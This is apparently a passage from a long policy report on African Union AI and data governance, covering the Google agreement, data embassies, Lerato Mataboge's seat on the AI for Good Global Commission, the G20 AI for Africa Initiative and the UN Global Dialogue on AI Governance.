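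National governments have often diverged from the framework. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, notes that enforcement is at each country's discretion. *Data policies in Africa* (Ferracane and González, 2025) found that 46 African economies restrict cross-border transfers. That figure overstates the conflict because it includes countries that only attach conditions, which the framework allows. But *Cross-border data flows in Africa*, by Musoni, Karkare and Teevan, found that some states impose data localisation despite the common policy, and attributes this to differences in politics, security concerns and economic priorities. The Commission has been working on more detailed rules. Panafrican News Agency's *AU begins talks on cross-border continental data sharing regulations* describes a workshop in Addis Ababa where experts reviewed drafts on data categories and cross-border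 flows.

For deals like the one with Google, the framework's advice on cloud services is more useful than its definitions. It recommends that customers have a right to move their data to another provider, that public bodies have standard contract terms protecting their ability to retrieve and delete data, and that local firms get a share of the work when a state buys foreign cloud services. It also recommends that states prefer "politically neutral partnerships" that respect national ownership. The AU has not disclosed whether the MoU includes any of this.

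Haddadi, the Commission's deputy chairperson, set out its wider position in Algiers on 28 March 2026, five weeks after the signing. In Haddadi (2026), *Statement by H.E Selma Malika Haddadi, AUC Deputy Chairperson*, she argued that the AU's long-term plan could not rest on "fragile, externally concentrated" digital foundations, and recalled that the AU had found security weaknesses in its own headquarters systems in 2023. One of her five priorities was "compute and data localisation capacity", meaning data centres, cloud storage and processing power. This is compatible with the 2022 framework, because being able to store data at home does not mean forbidding it to leave. The Peace and Security Council went further in April by backing policies that support localisation.

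### Capacity or dependence

The argument for working with companies like Google is largely about cost and time. The framework notes that a small business or a ministry short of money can rent cloud services instead of buying servers. It also acknowledges that foreign companies supply much of this infrastructure in Africa, and concludes that governments need partnerships. Murito argues that the greatest risk is "missed use", meaning the benefits people lose by not using AI. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is reasonable, because a teacher who needs help with lesson plans this year gains little from a data centre that may open in 2030.

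Critics doubt that such partnerships lead to independence. *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (Jani, 2026), an essay published by the University of Oxford, draws on research in Kenya to argue that sovereignty projects can deepen dependence because they rely on foreign infrastructure, capital and expertise. (The byline is Bulelani Jani, but the biographical note names Bulelani Jili, an assistant professor at Georgetown University.) Chinese firms build much of Africa's network infrastructure and make most of its affordable phones, while American firms dominate operating systems and applications. African companies mostly sell connections to customers, using foreign equipment.

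Jani is particularly critical of what he calls the "skills fix", the belief that training people will solve structural problems. He argues that training programmes place foreign companies inside public institutions and prepare workers for low-value jobs, without changing who owns the platforms. Google's offers fit this description quite well, since training is their largest component. The objection about low-value jobs applies less to civil servants, who already have jobs and may later write the rules for AI companies.

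TechTrendsKE's concern about purchasing is more relevant to officials. Government contracts often run for three to five years and renewal terms tend to favour the existing supplier, so staff who learned on Google's tools may keep buying them. The site does not reject the training for that reason. It suggests that the Commission could strengthen governments' bargaining position by harmonising procurement standards and insisting on systems that work with one another, neither of which would require the Commission to own servers.

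Jani argues convincingly that training does not transfer control. His argument that it deepens dependence is less convincing, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the training. Kenyans would probably use American software with or without the courses. The danger is greater when a government treats a training agreement as its whole sovereignty policy, a mistake the AU's headline about "sovereign AI" encourages.

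### Regional data centres and data embassies

African ministers and technology executives discussed other options in Tangier in April 2026, at a roundtable of the UN Economic Commission for Africa. UNECA's *African leaders champion sovereign data to strengthen economic security and continental integration* (2026) records calls for national "sovereign clouds" and for "AI factories", large data centres that would process African data locally. Adil El Youssefi, the head of Africa Data Centres, said the continent needed ten times its present capacity. Speakers also wanted governments to become anchor customers, to assure investors of some demand. El Youssefi's company would benefit from both the expansion and the government contracts, but the contracts would address a real difficulty, because a data centre without customers is a poor investment whoever owns it.

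Shared regional data centres make more sense than 55 national ones, since many African countries are too small to fill a large facility. Regional centres would keep data in Africa and could increase African ownership of hardware, depending on who invests. Vodacom's Egyptian venture shows the limits of that ownership, since other investors hold about 70% of the venture and Britain's Vodafone owns most of Vodacom. A regional centre also would not necessarily run African models. Vodacom has chosen Google's cloud and Gemini for its own business, according to TelecomDrive's *Vodacom Picks Google Cloud to Boost Africa's AI Advancement*.

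A shared centre raises a legal problem, because one country's records would sit on another's territory. Charles Molapisi, the technology chief of MTN, a mobile operator in 19 African countries, described a proposed solution, "data embassies", to Fierce Network. MTN is building data centres in Nigeria and South Africa, where neighbouring governments could install their own servers under their own laws. Those governments' engineers would maintain the servers and could remove them, and the host country could not interfere with them. Africa Renewal's *Africa pushes for data sovereignty and digital Independence* (2026) reports that participants in Tangier saw this as a way for smaller economies to avoid the cost of building alone.

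MTN cannot grant that immunity itself. Nigeria or South Africa would have to do so by law or treaty, as Luxembourg did when it agreed to host Estonia's data embassy in 2017. The guest country would still depend on the host's electricity and cables, and on the host's willingness to keep the agreement during a dispute. Even so, a data embassy offers more legal control than ordinary cloud storage. The AU Commission could help by drafting model terms for such treaties, since it already drafts model laws and its framework calls for regional data infrastructure.

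Molapisi thinks a country can be sovereign over its data but not over its computing, since the chips come from abroad and the most advanced models will probably remain centralised. He does not claim that data embassies would make Africa self-sufficient. Some governments want more than sovereignty over their data. In July 2026 Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo backed Africa Umoja AI, an initiative to advance AI "by Africa, for Africa", according to the GSMA (2026). To produce its own models, the initiative would need chips from the same foreign suppliers.

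## A seat on the AI for Good Global Commission

In July 2026 Mataboge became a founding member of the AI for Good Global Commission, an advisory body of politicians, business executives and heads of international organisations. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technologies, convened the commission and provides its secretariat. The co-chairs are Paul Kagame, Rwanda's president, and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the American software company Salesforce. ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is vice-chair. Mataboge serves alongside representatives of several companies that supply Africa's AI, but her seat gives her no authority over those companies.

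### Members and powers

ITEdgeNews, an African technology site, lists 44 founding members. Judging by their job titles, 27 come from companies and investment funds, eight from national governments, six from international organisations (including Mataboge) and three from foundations and trade bodies. The companies include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and Japan's Sakana AI, which develop AI models, and Nvidia, which designs AI chips. OpenAI, Meta and the governments of the United States and China are not on the list.

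The AU already deals with some of the companies represented on the commission. James Manyika, who represents Google, is far more senior than the regional director who signed the February agreement with Mataboge. If the work with Google stalls, Mataboge can ask him about it. Margherita Della Valle runs Vodafone, the majority owner of Vodacom.

Besides Mataboge, the members with African posts are Kagame; the digital ministers Emma Theofelus of Namibia, Bosun Tijani of Nigeria and Cina Lawson of Togo; and Ralph Mupita, the head of MTN. Whitehead (2026) counts eight African seats in *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission*. That probably includes Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the Nigerian head of the World Trade Organization, and Khaled El-Enany, the Egyptian head of UNESCO. Both answer to a worldwide membership, so six is a better count of the people who can speak for African institutions.

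According to the AI for Good Global Commission's *About Us* page, members meet once a year at ITU's AI for Good summit. They study how people, data, applications and AI agents work together, and issue "calls to action", which are short statements of shared priorities with specific initiatives attached. The page lists no power to make rules, and governments and companies can ignore a call to action. On that schedule, Mataboge can expect two more meetings, in 2027 and 2028, before her term ends in early 2029.

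The Global Commission has three focus areas, which it calls trust, access and impact. Access is the closest to Mataboge's work, since it covers infrastructure and skills, particularly in developing countries. Trust includes how much intervention responsible AI development needs. Companies hold well over half the seats, so the Global Commission is unlikely to recommend rules that would cost them much. An earlier version of *About Us* named civil society among the groups the Commission brings together, but the later version does not. More members are due to join, which could change the balance.

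### The first meeting

The Global Commission first met on 8 July 2026, during ITU's summit in Geneva. Benioff had said that members would discuss infrastructure, trust and safety, and the use of AI in health, education, food security and disaster response, according to Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission*. Axios doubted that such a varied group could agree on concrete goals, and thought it was most likely to agree on goals for the 2.2 billion people who lack internet access. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the meeting did make those people its priority.

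ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) reports that the commissioners called for urgent action on trust, equitable access and practical uses of AI, but it records no pledge, budget or deadline from them. Kagame said neither the public nor the private sector could deliver alone, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

None of these accounts quotes Mataboge or establishes whether she attended, and she does not appear to have commented publicly on the Global Commission since. Her official profile, the AI for Good Global Commission's *H.E. Lerato Dorothy Mataboge*, covers her career and education but not her views on AI. It also lists a seat on the board of South Africa's export credit insurer, which protects exporters and their lenders against customers who fail to pay.

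### An opening for African members

That experience could be useful if the Global Commission follows the advice of Munga, who studies African technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. She wants it to use its corporate members to raise private capital and "blended" finance, in which public or charitable money takes on some of the risk so that private investors will join. For example, if a development bank agrees to bear the first $20 million of losses on a $100 million data centre, commercial lenders face much less risk. She cites an African Development Bank estimate that the continent's infrastructure funding falls short by $68 billion to $100 billion a year.

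Munga's main point is that Africa has the largest group of policymakers on the Global Commission, which gives them an opening to agree on shared priorities and shape its agenda from the start. She suggests that they begin with the AU's AI strategy and the African AI Declaration, which sets out seven priorities, including talent, data, compute and investment. Some already cooperate, since Namibia, Nigeria and Togo all backed the Africa Umoja AI initiative in the same month. Mataboge is the obvious person to bring the group together because she is the only one whose job covers the whole continent, though Kagame has far more political influence.

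However, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, its scientific panel on AI and its long-running forum on the information society also met in Geneva that month, with similar agendas. Munga asks what the Global Commission can deliver that they cannot. The most convincing answer is that it includes executives who can commit their companies' money and technology.

Munga also sees a warning in the Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development, which ITU and UNESCO launched in 2010 and which Kagame also co-chaired. Over fifteen years it made more than seventy recommendations and helped start lasting projects such as Giga, which connects schools to the internet. But it missed several of its targets, including getting everyone online, and Africa remains furthest from that goal. Kagame, however, says the Broadband Commission delivered results, citing increased connectivity on every continent.

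Neither the missed target nor the rise in connectivity shows how much difference the Broadband Commission made. Connectivity would have risen anyway as operators built networks and phones became cheaper, and no advisory body could have connected everyone. The lesson may be to choose targets that the members can meet themselves. Universal internet access depended on hundreds of governments and operators, whereas Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia could give African researchers more computing time largely on their own.

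### The G20 in Cape Town

The AU has more formal standing in the G20, the group of major economies, which it joined as a full member in 2023. In 2025, South Africa became the first African country to hold the G20 presidency, and it hosted the group's digital and AI meetings in Cape Town at the end of September.

For the AU, the main result was the AI for Africa Initiative, which it developed with the South African presidency. The chair's statement, the G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), describes it as a voluntary platform for cooperation between the G20 and the AU. The initiative focuses on computing power, talent, datasets and infrastructure, much as Mataboge had in Addis Ababa, but the statement only encourages voluntary contributions to fund it. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank for developing countries, supported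 the initiative and mentioned a possible AI for Africa Fund, but did not explain how that would relate to the earlier plan for an Africa AI Fund.

The digital economy ministers' meeting ended without a joint declaration because the United States rejected the draft, according to *A networked approach to capacity building* by Research ICT Africa, a digital policy think tank in Cape Town. The G20 works by consensus, so one refusal was enough to block it. South Africa instead issued a chair's statement, which can summarise the discussion without every member's consent but commits none of them. The think tank does not give the American reasons. It regrets the loss of a "binding commitment", which overstates the matter because G20 declarations are political promises, not treaties. Still, a promise from all the members would have given the AU something to hold them to. The United States was also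 due to take over the presidency for 2026 and set the G20's agenda.

Haddadi gave the keynote at the AI for Africa summit on 30 September. In *Keynote Statement*, she argued that the AU's place in the G20 made it a co-author of the group's decisions. She described digital sovereignty as entering partnerships from a position of strength and asked for support for the initiative.

She also greeted Mataboge by name, so Mataboge was probably there, but her part in the meetings is unclear. Mataboge's department may well have helped design the initiative, but in the statement the chair credits only the AU as a whole.

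### A common position at the UN Global Dialogue

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every UN member state. The General Assembly established it in August 2025, and its first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, just before the Global Commission met. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations and more than 60 ministers took part. The Dialogue cannot make binding decisions, but it can develop shared expectations of how states should behave.

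Before the session, Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* urged African delegations to arrive with a coordinated position. African countries have different AI policies, so each tends to negotiate alone with much stronger powers, which can offer incentives to some and divide the rest. The Dialogue's mandate includes interoperability, or making different countries' rules work together. Research ICT Africa saw this as a chance to insist on the AU strategy as the African reference point. It also wanted governments to set up independent oversight at home, because many both regulate and use AI.

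The case for coordination is strong, but the strategy is a rather weak basis for it. Interoperability requires rules specific enough to compare, such as which uses of AI need approval and what evidence a developer must supply, and the strategy mostly leaves these choices to governments. The guidelines on governance and regulation that ministers considered in Libreville in October would be more useful, if the AU adopts them.

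There is little sign that African states followed the advice. On 7 July the ministers of Chad and Rwanda each spoke for their own country, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. A country can give its own speech and still support a common position, as Germany's minister did by aligning a national speech with a statement that a European Commission official delivered for the whole EU. In the transcript, neither Chad's minister nor Rwanda's makes a similar reference to a joint African statement.

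Both African speeches addressed governance across borders. Chad's minister offered to help build regional governance in Central Africa and asked for support that reflects each country's means. Rwanda's minister, Paula Ingabire, said that companies struggle to expand across borders "when every market has a different rulebook". She cited the African AI Declaration as evidence that the continent was harmonising its rules. Her argument is close to Research ICT Africa's, though based on a different document.

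Most African states also belong to the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries. Uruguay spoke for the coalition at the session, as the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) records, so these states were represented collectively, but not as an African group. It is unclear whether the AU or the African states also made a joint statement during the two days.

African priorities still did well in the outcome. The session's co-chairs found growing agreement that countries need the capacity to develop and govern AI as well as access to it, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. African coordination may have had little to do with this. Tanner and colleagues note that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. A common African position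 would matter more for specific requests, such as asking foreign regulators to recognise African rules. The next opportunity is the second session, in New York in May 2027, after which the Dialogue has no mandate to meet again.

### Mataboge on the dangers of AI

The Global Commission's work on trust will bring Mataboge into discussions of risk. The Commission's *Strategic Overview* raises concerns about the concentration of compute and data, and about how reliance on generative AI could affect people's judgement and learning, especially among the young. Munga also lists job disruption, the exploitation of workers who label training data, state surveillance of government critics and security incidents involving AI agents. She wants the Global Commission to work out practical responses to the risks that the UN's scientific panel identifies each year. According to Tanner and colleagues, the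 panel found in its first report that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind.

Mataboge has warned that AI could deepen the digital divide. She does not discuss misuse, loss of control, job losses or military use in her 2024 vision statement, or in her quoted remarks in the AU's press releases on the Addis Ababa dialogue, Davos and the Google agreement and in the two news reports of her Libreville speech.
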